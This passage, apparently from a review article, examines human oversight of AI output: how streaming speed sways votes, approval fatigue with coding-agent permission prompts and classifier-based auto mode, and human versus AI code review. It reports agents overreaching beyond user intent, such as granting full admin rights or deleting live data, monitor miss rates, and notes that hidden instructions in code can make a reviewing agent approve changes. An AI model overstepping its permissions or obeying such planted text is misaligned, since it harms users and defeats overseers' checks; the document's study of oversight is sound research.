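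Among answers to the same prompt, being a replay lowered an answer's chance of winning a non-tied vote by 25.8 percentage points (standard error 4.4). Replays won 22 percent of the 474 non-tied votes between a replay and a fresh answer.

Another comparison used 265 stored texts that had received decisive votes both when they streamed and when they appeared at once. On average, the same text won 57 percent of its decisive votes when it streamed and 29 percent when it appeared at once. The draw didn't assign these appearances, so the comparison is not itself a randomised experiment, but it shows that differences in the text cannot explain the penalty.

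Voters could also label their votes. When the same text appeared at once, they were 23 points less likely to call it complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect. The labels were optional, and people may have picked them to justify a preference they already had. But if the way text appears can make voters more likely to call it incorrect, their votes are a poor guide to accuracy.

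Part of the penalty comes from seeing the two answers side by side. A replay next to an answer that was still streaming lowered the thumbs-up rate by 3.0 percentage points, from a base of 5.6 percent, while a replay next to another replay lowered it by 1.4 points. The evidence comes mostly from simple questions that many people asked in the same words, such as what the capital of France is. The ten most common prompts supplied 62 percent of the answers eligible for the draw.

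There are two likely reasons for the penalty. People may value an answer more when they can see what looks like effort behind it. Psychologists call this the labor illusion, and earlier experiments found it when travel websites showed customers the search in progress. Gradual text may also be easier to follow, while text that appears all at once is easier to skim. We can't tell from the votes which explanation is right. Efendić and colleagues found that people distrusted slow forecasting algorithms, but their participants couldn't watch the algorithms work.

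### A comfortable pace

*Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman, 2025) gives some support to the second explanation. The researchers asked 297 people to imagine that they were writing a story or a business document with an AI tool. Each person clicked a button to continue a passage, and the new text appeared at 160, 600 or 6,000 words a minute. In two deliberately strange versions, the characters appeared in reverse or random order. The researchers had written all the passages beforehand with GPT-4's help and randomly assigned them to the speeds.

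People found 600 words a minute most comfortable and rated the text's quality highest at that speed. The way the text appeared had a fairly large effect on comfort but explained only about 2 percent of the variation in quality ratings, and even that figure includes the backwards and random versions, which scored worst. Some participants still attributed qualities of the text to its speed. One felt that the slower versions were too detailed and the faster ones lacked depth.

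Zhou and colleagues call 600 words a minute slightly faster than average reading, but it is about two and a half times the average reading speed Brysbaert found. People seem to like text to appear much faster than they can read it. People in pilot tests found even 160 words a minute extremely slow, although that is faster than most people type.

### Slow answers and follow-up questions

If people prefer answers that appear gradually, they might prefer them even more when they appear slowly. *Worth the Wait?* tested this with 324,029 compar:IA conversations in which both answers streamed. Slow answers are often long answers to hard questions, so the researchers isolated delays caused by congestion, which are unrelated to the question, by comparing days when a model was slow for other visitors with days when it was fast.

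Doubling the time to the last word had no detectable effect on the votes. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 5.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.4, which rules out any large benefit. It also lowered the chance that a visitor asked a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23 percent. Most of this drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations, in which visitors typically waited about a minute or longer for both answers. A similar analysis of 4.4 million ChatGPT replies also found that people were less likely to continue after a slow reply.

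These times include both the wait for the first word and the streaming, so the result doesn't show which put people off. Tan and colleagues saw no drop in prompts after a 20-second wait, but their participants had tasks to finish and couldn't just stop when they lost interest.

A drop in follow-up questions could matter for oversight, because asking for a source or challenging a doubtful claim is one way to check an answer. But a user may stop because the first answer was enough. The study did not examine what people would have asked, so it is unclear whether the delays prevented any useful checks.

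### Slowing the stream for difficult text

Xiao and Yang propose adjusting the streaming speed to the text, so that a philosophical explanation appears more slowly than a bedtime story. They want to save computing power, since a service that generates text faster than one user can read it may be keeping another user waiting.

Their system needs an estimate of how hard each passage is. One version uses the Gunning-Fog index, a readability formula based on the length of sentences and the share of long words. The other asks the language model to score each passage as it writes, from 1 for the most demanding to 10 for the easiest, and hides the score from the reader. The system then divides its capacity among the answers it is streaming:

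speed of an answer = total capacity × [½ × (its score / sum of all scores) + ½ × (1 / number of answers)]

Suppose the system can stream 12 words a second in total and has two answers to stream, a hard one with a score of 3 and an easy one with a score of 9. At a uniform speed, each would get 6 words a second. Under the formula, the hard answer streams at 12 × (½ × 0.25 + ½ × 0.5) = 4.5 words a second (270 a minute) and the easy one at 7.5 (450 a minute).

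To find out how fast people want text to appear, Xiao and Yang showed 200 people a selection from ten passages. The text paused repeatedly so that each person could ask for a faster or slower speed until it felt right. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the typical preferred speeds, compared with 0.83 for the Gunning-Fog index. But the passages were written to range from very easy to very hard, and a service would more often have the harder task of telling apart answers of similar difficulty.

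Xiao and Yang count readers as satisfied if the text appears at least as fast as they prefer. To satisfy 95 percent of readers, text streamed at a constant speed must appear at 13.2 words a second, or about 790 words a minute. Adapting the speed with the Gunning-Fog index lowers the average to 11.8 words a second and saves 10 percent of the computing. Adapting it with the model's scores lowers the average to 10.95 and saves 17 percent.

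They also give a much larger figure, a saving of 63 percent, for a service that would otherwise stream at 45 words a second. Most of that saving would come from capping every answer at 21.2 words a second, the speed that satisfies 99 percent of people reading the easy text in their example. That cap alone would save 53 percent, and slowing the hard text further would add about 10 percentage points.

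Xiao and Yang calculated satisfaction from the preferred speeds without having anyone read a stream that adapted as it went. Their data checks may also have made the method look better by removing people whose preferences contradicted the theory. In a first study of 100 people, they excluded anyone who preferred a faster speed for an economics passage than for a bedtime story, on the grounds that such a person was probably not paying attention.

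They did not test whether the slower stream helps people understand difficult text or notice mistakes in it. Difficulty is also a poor guide to where the mistakes are. A short, plain sentence can give the wrong dose of a medicine, and this system would stream that sentence faster. Rastogi and colleagues tested a policy that gives people more time when the AI is less confident, which is at least meant to direct their attention to likely errors.

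### Catching errors

None of these studies measured how many planted errors people caught at different display speeds. They measured how good an answer seemed, how comfortable it was to read, or whether people kept using the chatbot. A delay could therefore make people think better of an answer without helping them judge whether it was right.

Tan and colleagues suggest that designers might slow down some answers on purpose, but they worry that the delay could deceive people. Someone who knows little about a subject may mistake the pause for careful reasoning and trust the answer too much. The researchers recommend telling users about such delays or letting them control the pace. In their study, the length of the wait did not significantly change participants' trust, so this danger is plausible but has not been demonstrated.

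Older reading research gives some idea of how long checking takes. Brysbaert describes tests in which students had to mark a word that did not fit its paragraph. They read more than 300 words a minute on very easy text, but only about 130 to 212 on harder passages. At the slower rates, a 300-word answer would take between 85 and 138 seconds instead of 76. The tests are only a rough guide, partly because marking the words took time and partly because readers could find the errors without looking anything up. Checking a claim against a source would take much longer.

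Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment by Tombaugh and colleagues, from the days of early computer terminals, that measured comprehension at four display speeds. People understood more at about 300 words a minute than at 150 or 9,600, but they understood no more at 300 than at 1,200. A stream of 25 tokens a second is close to 1,200 words a minute, so it may do little harm to ordinary comprehension. But a reader can understand a false statement without noticing that it is false.

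*Worth the Wait?* proposes an experiment that would come closer to measuring oversight. Participants would see the same answers, either at a readable pace or mostly in a final burst, and half would learn that software had set the pace. Before giving an overall opinion, all participants would judge how likely a specific claim was to be correct. If the answers contained known errors, researchers could count the false claims people accepted and the true ones they rejected. They would also need to record how long people spent reading after the last word appeared, since someone with a fast stream might then check the answer or move on.

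## Coding agents that ask permission for each action

A coding agent is a program in which a language model works through a software task by choosing one action after another. It edits files and runs commands on the user's computer, so its mistakes, unlike a chatbot's, can do harm before anyone sees them. Many coding agents ask the user for permission before they act. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, did so by default until August 2026, when Anthropic began replacing most of these requests with an automated check and published the data behind its decision.

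### From request to prompt

The model cannot run commands itself. It writes a request, for example to run `npm test`, which starts a project's tests, and the program around it decides whether to carry out the request. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program first checks for a rule that forbids the action, then for one that requires the user's approval, then for one that permits it. Commands that only read, such as listing the files in a folder, normally run without approval. If neither a rule nor this default covers the action, the program pauses the agent and prompts the user for approval.

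The prompt for `npm test` has a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command and a question about whether to proceed. The user can say yes, say yes and stop further questions about commands of that form, hand approval over to the automated check, or say no. She can add a comment to a plain yes or no. If she refuses without a comment, the agent usually stops, but if she gives a reason, it continues with that as guidance.

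A coding agent that asks permission for each action is a gate in Baum and Laux's terms. Its decision window never closes, because the agent waits until the user answers. The strain comes from the number of prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) puts the number at dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle people's files, mentions hundreds in a single session. At 200 prompts a day, checking each one for 30 seconds would take an hour and 40 minutes.

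Thirty seconds is also too short to review some commands. The line `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever the file contains, so the user has to open the file to know what she is approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 105 of 290 user reports partly to problems with the user's review. In 80 of them, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds the same weakness across commercial agents. Requests to edit a file often include a preview of the change, but most prompts are for commands and show only the raw line.

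### Approval fatigue

After many routine requests, a person can develop approval fatigue and say yes without taking in what she is approving. Research on browser warnings similarly found that people pay less attention to a warning each time they see it.

Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of permission prompts, up from the 93 percent reported in an earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. This high rate does not prove that users are inattentive, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97 percent if 3 percent of the requests deserved refusal. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe commands, but thinks a rate this high suggests that many people click by reflex.

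Users' settings suggest that many are tired of permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without asking. Five percent allowed every command, and another 43 percent allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts switched off.

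For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about such decisions. They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. If a program learned from a tired user's clicks and stopped asking, it would keep acting without her review even when she was no longer tired.

### One dangerous command per session

To find out whether people notice a bad request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if a tester approved it. Anthropic gave the same commands to its classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow or block an action.

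The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6 percent), and the classifier blocked 937 (89 percent).

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers to the classifier would have stopped six more commands. Adding the classifier to the testers would have stopped 800 more.

Early in a session, testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they blocked about 5 percent, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue during the session seems to explain this decline, but it explains only a small part of the failure, since testers who had just started already missed 83 percent. They may have formed the habit of clicking yes in their own work, not understood the commands, or not cared. The decline is also uncertain because each tester saw only one planted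 command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Testers who click fastest reach 50 prompts soonest, so unless the vendor chose at random when to plant the command, the late group may have contained more careless people.

The testers were paid to work on a stranger's project and had little to lose, so they might have read less carefully than a developer whose own database is at risk. But people usually try harder when they know they are being evaluated.

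Planting one dangerous command per session tests whether developers stay alert for rare events. This is close to ordinary use, where dangerous commands are also rare. But it is a poor measure of how well developers judge a command they have reason to examine, so the 13.6 percent figure is not a good estimate of people's ability to recognise danger.

The 89 percent also means little without a false-alarm rate, since a classifier that blocked everything would score 100 percent. Anthropic's earlier article reports that the classifier used at the time wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. That classifier also missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, so real cases may be harder to catch than the planted ones.

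### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic's second comparison uses sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. An AI model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured harm, with examples ranging from overwriting a scratch file (0) to deleting rows from a live database (7) and leaking a company's entire source code (10). The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, so that Anthropic could exclude damage that users had requested.

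Among the flagged sessions, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained unrequested harm of severity 7 or more, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. The rate was lower with the classifier at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Unlike the experiment, these sessions involve real projects with real stakes, but nobody assigned users to a mode. People who keep manual approval may work on more delicate systems, where an error does more damage. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the monitoring flagged more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other, the harmful share in that mode would fall without any gain in safety. Session length probably biases the comparison against the classifier, because sessions that use it can run longer and give the agent more chances to do harm.

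Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and it benefits when customers leave agents running for hours. It designed the comparisons, and an AI model did the grading. The gap in the experiment is too wide for a moderate bias to explain, but the gap in the flagged sessions is narrower and depends on more of Anthropic's choices.

Independent evidence supports the claim about people better than the claim about the classifier. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64 percent said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share was 21 percent for reading passwords and other sensitive files and 36 percent for access to the internet or outside services. Even among developers who carefully review most of the code an agent writes, 61 percent often approved at least one kind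 of action without close review.

Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70 percent said they often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. The exact percentages may be off because the sample was not representative and people were describing their own habits, but there was no sign that developers who had heard of a problem reviewed actions more carefully.

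### Plans and single actions

Claude Code can also present a plan before it changes anything. Users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of single actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more.

They may, but the size of a plan could produce the same gap. Suppose a user objects to 3 percent of single actions, and that her objections are independent of one another. The chance that she objects to at least one action in a plan of 16 is

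1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39 percent

She would then reject plans at the rate Anthropic observed while reading them no more carefully than the prompts.

Users may also reject a safe plan, pressing "No, keep planning" because they would like a different design. Wu and colleagues found that developers intervene mostly over such matters. Of those surveyed, 65 percent gave a misunderstood task as a reason for intervening and 54 percent a wrong or overcomplicated approach, but only 34 percent a risky command. A developer reading a plan is well placed to judge whether the agent has understood her, but with a one-line command she mostly has to judge whether it is safe, and she may not know.

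Asking fewer, larger questions therefore makes sense even if people read plans no more carefully than requests for single actions. Each question is more likely to contain something worth rejecting, and one interruption can replace what might have been 16. But Anthropic didn't plant dangerous steps in plans, so its data cannot show whether users would catch them.

An agent can depart from a plan after the user approves it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. Several treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done. One looked at the plan and the result but did not care what happened in between.

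The interviews revealed four kinds of oversight work. Before giving an agent a task, developers set limits, for example by listing things it must never delete. They worked out a plan with it and divided the task into small pieces. While it ran, they could watch its log and reasoning, and afterwards they reviewed the result. They put much of their effort into the planning and the final review. Most never sought out the agent's reasoning while it worked, and those who did mostly skimmed it. Some waited for indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. One developer found that when she caught an agent going wrong, correcting it rarely worked, and she had to stop it, rewrite her instructions and start again.

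Developers also relied on passing tests, quick scans and, where they did not know the subject, trust in the agent to get through the final review. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to a system that produces more than anyone can follow. They think developers saw watching an agent as unnecessary partly because the tasks were small and finished quickly. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and this reason applies less to developers who now leave agents running for hours.

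Limits set beforehand can also fail to stop an agent from overreaching. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some relied on an AI reviewer, and some wrote their own policies about which consequences to allow. The policies stopped less overreach than the other two methods. People also explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions while the agent was running.

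### Letting the classifier set the pace

In auto mode, which Anthropic has made the default, the agent no longer waits for a person before most actions. According to *permission modes*, a page of Anthropic's documentation, the user's own rules are checked first. Reading files and editing those in the project folder mostly need no further approval, since the user can undo an edit with version control, software that keeps earlier copies. Most other actions go to the classifier, which compares them with what the user asked for. In one case at Anthropic, an employee wanted read-only access to billing data, and the classifier blocked the agent when it tried to assign a role with full administrative control.

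Anthropic's earlier article describes the classifier as working in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks an action, a slower second stage reasons about the action and may allow it. The first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary actions, and the second cuts this to 0.4 percent. An agent that takes 200 harmless actions a day would therefore be wrongly stopped about once a day instead of 17 times.

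The smoother pace makes the system somewhat less safe. On the 52 real cases, the first stage alone missed 6.6 percent, while the two stages together missed 17 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. A user who is paying attention has an advantage over the classifier here because she knows what she meant.

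When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program returns to manual prompts. The user now approves only exceptions, which may be fairly rare. At Gusto, which uses auto mode, about 10 percent of sessions include a block. Each prompt is more likely to deserve attention, but it may also reach someone who hasn't followed the agent's work for an hour. Bainbridge's plant operators had the same difficulty when called in suddenly.

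A user can write a rule that makes the agent always ask before taking the actions she specifies. She can also tell the agent in conversation to wait for her review before a deployment, and the classifier will enforce this. However, the program may condense a long conversation and lose her instruction, so Anthropic recommends a written rule for any requirement that must hold throughout the session.

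Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that customers depend on) themselves. It had earlier conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully. The experiment doesn't contradict this, because it compared the classifier with typical users rather than careful ones.

Auto mode spread quickly. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced a preview for one business plan on 24 March, and by 10 July all users could choose auto mode. On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would make auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps on those plans the following week, and that it would notify the administrators of large organisations before any change there. In current versions of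 Claude Code, terminal sessions on every plan start in auto mode unless someone has chosen a different setting, except in organisations with Anthropic's settings for American health-privacy law, where sessions still start with manual prompts.

The published data cover only Claude Code, so how often the classifier errs on tasks in the other apps is unknown. Users of those apps may be doing work that version control cannot restore. Business customers who adopted auto mode also submit about 25 percent more proposed code changes, which leaves more to review at the end.

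### Supporting the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) draws a different conclusion from the same fatigue. It argues that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people who supervise automation for long periods lose the attention, judgment and practical skill that supervision requires. It therefore recommends that designers treat the needs of the person as seriously as the abilities of the agent. If the paper is right, a developer who has left approvals to a classifier for a year may be less able to do the high-stakes review that Anthropic still asks of her.

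They favour setting limits in advance and automating checks that need no judgment, rather than prompting the user for every action. The program should slow the user down at chosen moments, such as before a step with serious consequences, when it could ask her what assumption her approval rests on. She might also record her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, as some participants did in laboratory studies of AI advice.

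For the rest, they propose batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and shows all the changes together. The user reviews about as much at once as she would in a plan, but she is judging work the agent has already done. This suits edits she can undo, but irreversible actions, such as deleting a customer database, still need a check beforehand.

Employers would have to enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks, schedule regular practice without AI and arrange shared shifts for long-running work. Anthropic's experiment suggests that breaks can only help so much. Even if a break returned a tired tester to her starting level, she would catch only about 17 percent of dangerous commands.

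Planted test errors might help more. An organisation would insert known mistakes into an agent's output and check whether the overseer caught them, as Anthropic did once with each of its testers. An overseer who missed one could be given a break, a different task or retraining. Regular tests would also make bad requests more common, which might make people look harder, though this is speculation. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could turn it into a performance score that people learn to game.

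They consider the objection that the harm to people's thinking is modest and will fade as users adapt, as happened with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas with an agent she must authorise actions while keeping track of a plan with many steps, and that agents are changing faster than people can adapt to them. The distinction between agents and search engines is convincing. The evidence of lasting harm is weaker, since it comes largely from other kinds of automation, developers' own accounts and an early study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI.

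Mitchell and her co-authors partly agree with others who expect better explanations and fuller logs to solve the problem, but point out that explanations can be wrong and that tired people seldom read them closely. A better interface also cannot shorten people's shifts or give them expertise they lack. The remedies Mitchell and her co-authors propose are largely untested on people who supervise agents, and they accept that users may dislike the added friction.

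The last objection is that agents will become so well aligned with what people want that nobody needs to watch them. Mitchell and colleagues answer that no one has demonstrated this and that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. They also see a danger in training agents on users' approval, because tired overseers tend to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, and training could teach agents to write more of them. They argue that before training on approvals, developers should check them against an independent measure of how well people were overseeing the agent.

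## Reviewing code that agents write

A coding agent usually submits finished work as a pull request, a proposal to change a project's shared code. The request includes a short description and shows every added and removed line. Automated tests run on the changes, and colleagues can comment or ask for corrections. Someone with the authority to accept the request then merges the changes into the shared code or closes the request. The reviewer judges finished work rather than approving a single action, as they would at a permission prompt.

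If the project requires an approval before merging, the review is a gate, and its decision window stays open until someone responds. Developers can also undo a merge with a revert, a new change that restores the earlier code. But a revert won't bring back customer records that the merged code has already deleted.

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) traces code review to formal inspections at IBM in 1976. It takes four goals from Bacchelli and Bird's study of Microsoft: finding defects, enforcing style standards, passing on knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes to the code. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) adds keeping the design coherent and making someone responsible for the result. Reviewers meet some of these goals better than others. Bacchelli and Bird found that most comments concerned style, small improvements and questions about intent, and another study at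 Microsoft concluded that reviews rarely catch deep errors in logic. A reviewer who finds no bug may still learn how the code works, which will help her when it breaks.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized business-software company, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit anyone's use.

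Active developers opened an average of 21.2 requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. By then, the company was labelling about 90 percent of requests as AI-authored. AI probably did not cause the whole increase. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month, their main estimate was a gain of 46 percent. The true effect could be larger or smaller, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The median request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

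The company also had more active developers by the end, and total requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its early-2025 level, so each reviewer handled about twice as many requests on average.

The number of requests that reviewers commented on less than doubled. The share of requests that got any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 percent. Meanwhile, the share reviewed by an AI bot rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Applying these shares to the growth in volume gives a rough estimate of how many requests got each kind of review, for every 100 in early 2025 and for the 310 that took their place.

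| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved or discussed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on about two-thirds more requests than before, close to the growth in the number of reviewers. Nearly all the rest of the increase was in silent approvals and changes that no person reviewed, and the unreviewed changes grew about ninefold. A reviewer may approve silently after reading carefully and finding nothing to mention, but a reviewer with twice the load has less time to read carefully.

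AI-authored requests also took about 20 percent longer from the first human review to the merge than other requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. That time includes hours when nobody was looking at the request, so it doesn't show whether reviewers spent more or less time reading. AI-authored requests drew 9 percent more human comments but no more rounds of revision.

Delays across the company grew through 2025. At the peak, one in ten merged requests took longer than about 66 hours from the first saved change to the merge. That figure later fell because more requests were merged without human comment. Among requests that people did comment on, the same measure peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge.

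He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of requests that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 percent, which the researchers regard as essentially flat, and the share that were reverts fell slightly. In the week after an AI-authored request, its author was about 5 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix, but the increase for new features was about the same. This suggests that the author was busy rather than cleaning up after a faulty change. Still, these measures could miss a good deal of harm. Developers can revert a faulty change only after someone notices the fault, and code that becomes harder to maintain may never lead to a revert. The merge rate is also a weaker sign of quality once reviewers become more lenient.

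The researchers call the gain in output an upper bound because conditions at the company were unusually favourable. The company was keen on AI, paid for unlimited use and had many new repositories, which store a project's code and history. Adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44 percent in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, where the effect was not statistically significant. A smaller gain would presumably add less to reviewers' workload, although older code may also be harder to review.

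### Fast merges on GitHub

Agents had already begun submitting pull requests in large numbers to GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, collected 456,535 requests that five coding agents had opened by 22 June 2025. OpenAI's Codex, launched only that May, accounted for 90 percent of them. One developer submitted 164 requests in three days with an agent's help, nearly as many as the 176 they had written in three years without one.

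The comparison between agents and people used 7,122 agent requests and 6,628 human requests from the same popular projects. The table leaves out Cursor and Claude Code, which each had fewer than 150 requests in this sample.

| Who wrote the request | Accepted | Median hours to close if accepted | Median hours to close if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 77% | 3.9 | 27.6 |
| OpenAI Codex | 65% | 0.3 | 2.4 |
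| Devin | 49% | 2.2 | 93.9 |
| GitHub Copilot | 38% | 17.2 | 4.6 |

Half of the accepted Codex requests therefore closed within about 18 minutes of opening. This may be partly because some of the work was easy. Documentation made up 21 percent of Codex's requests but only 8 percent of people's, and a mistake in a help page rarely breaks a program. Judging by the acceptance rates, documentation probably made up just under 30 percent of accepted Codex requests. Even if all of those closed within 18 minutes, about three in ten of the others must have as well. Some of those were probably small fixes that a maintainer could check in that time.

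Shallow review could produce the same figure, and both explanations may be true, since people tend to look less closely at work they expect to be easy. A developer may also have read the agent's code before opening the request, in which case the measured time leaves out the real review. Li and colleagues suggest estimating review effort from comments, requested changes and follow-up corrections. Merging without a recorded review was common in the projects they studied, even for human work. In their data, 58 percent of the agents' requests got no explicit review, compared with 75 percent of people's.

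Those agents are now more than a year old, and a newer result from the company studied by He and colleagues shows the opposite, with AI-authored requests moving more slowly through review. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) cites data on more than 10,000 developers in which merged requests rose 98 percent while review time rose 91 percent. The difference may come from the setting, because a business has customers to protect and often requires approval, while an open-source maintainer can merge changes to her own project whenever she likes.

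Bhati cites a 2026 study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that tracked the extra output of more than 100,000 GitHub developers through to release. Autonomous agents raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 180 percent, the number of projects by 50 percent and the number of releases by only 30 percent. Testing and integration also come between writing code and releasing it, so the gap can't all be attributed to review.

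### Limiting output to what people can review

A team could accept only as much agent-written code as its reviewers can properly read, for instance by capping how many review requests each developer may have open at once. A cap keeps reviewers from falling behind and starting to skim. It also makes developers decide which potential agent-built changes are worth a colleague's time. The lost output may matter less than it seems, because few of the extra commits in Demirer and colleagues' study led to extra releases.

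A strict limit could still sacrifice much of the gain in output. At the company in He and colleagues' study, people were commenting on about 65 requests by the end for every 100 that the company had handled in early 2025. To keep commenting on 39 percent of requests, the company would have had to hold the total to about 167 instead of 310. Output per developer would then have risen by roughly 13 percent instead of 109. This rough estimate assumes that reviewers could not have commented on more requests than they did, but it shows why a manager who has promised to double output would resist such a limit.

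He and colleagues more mildly recommend that companies plan review capacity as carefully as they plan coding, with targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly. They also want companies to decide in advance which requests can be merged without human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read. At the company they studied, the official target counted only merged requests, so managers could meet it without noticing that reviews had become less thorough.

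### Letting agents review agents

Monperrus argues that agents should take over routine review entirely. His paper contains no new experiment, but he makes a strong case against the usual compromise, in which an agent writes code and a person must approve it. A model can produce hundreds of lines that look right but contain a subtle error. A reviewer is unlikely to find the error by reading the code, so she approves it because it looks plausible and the tests pass. The review then delays the company's work and provides little assurance. Both problems get worse as agents write faster.

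He would have an independent agent review each change, run the tests and block the merge if something fails. People would step in when an agent reports uncertainty or a change exceeds a set level of risk. People would also still decide on new architecture and on regulated code for which a named person must answer. For most bug fixes and small features, an agent's approval would be enough.

Monperrus's evidence that agents are ready for this is weaker. He relies heavily on SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix reported problems in real projects. The best agents now solve more than 80 percent, but fixing a known problem is a different skill from noticing an unknown one in someone else's code. According to Bhati, OpenAI also audited 138 of the test's tasks that one of its models often failed, and found serious flaws in the tests or instructions of 59.4 percent. Monperrus says that agents can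 share knowledge by writing explanations of each change, but a team learns nothing from these if nobody has time to read them. He admits that informal conversation between colleagues would suffer, and suggests mentoring and pair programming to make up for it.

The most serious worry is that the reviewing model may have the same blind spots as the model that wrote the code. Suppose an agent misreads a refund policy and counts the 30 days from purchase instead of delivery. It writes the code and a test based on the same misreading, so the test passes. A second copy of the model reviewing the code may well misread the policy the same way.

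Monperrus accepts that this can happen and proposes using several reviewers, built on different models or given different instructions, and merging only if they all agree. For security, he would add models that specialise in finding vulnerabilities. How much this helps depends on how far the reviewers' mistakes overlap. If two reviewers each miss 20 percent of defects and their misses are unrelated, only 4 percent of defects will get past both, but if they miss the same defects, 20 percent will. A specialised model may miss fewer defects overall, but the ones it misses could still be the ones the coding agent tends to create.

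Reviews of scientific papers give some idea of how much AI reviewers overlap. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 percent of the time, compared with 3.4 percent for human reviewers. Three AI reviewers together covered 83 percent of the parts of a paper that a human panel had criticised, but made only about 46 percent of the panel's specific criticisms. The AI reviewers were still useful, since 81.8 percent of the points that only they raised were correct. These results suggest that a second AI reviewer would add fewer new criticisms than a second person would. However, the study covered papers rather than code, and reviewers who make the same criticisms don't necessarily miss the same problems.

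The agent that writes the code and the agent that reviews it often come from the same company. Li and colleagues found that GitHub's review bot wrote 91 percent of the bot reviews on pull requests from GitHub Copilot. An attacker can also hide instructions in a comment or a variable name that tell a reviewing agent to approve the change. Monperrus concedes that nobody has fully solved this problem and that human reviewers are not vulnerable to it.

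The company that doubled its output comes closest to a trial of his proposal, because AI bots were reviewing 84 percent of its requests by the end and quality did not visibly collapse. But people were still reviewing two-thirds of the requests, so the company tested reducing human review rather than eliminating it.

### Asking for more evidence where the risk is higher

Bhati proposes requiring different kinds of evidence for code changes, and more of it for riskier ones. He asks what independent evidence remains if one model writes a change and another approves it. He also doesn't want a person to read every line, because that would limit agents to the speed of their reviewers.

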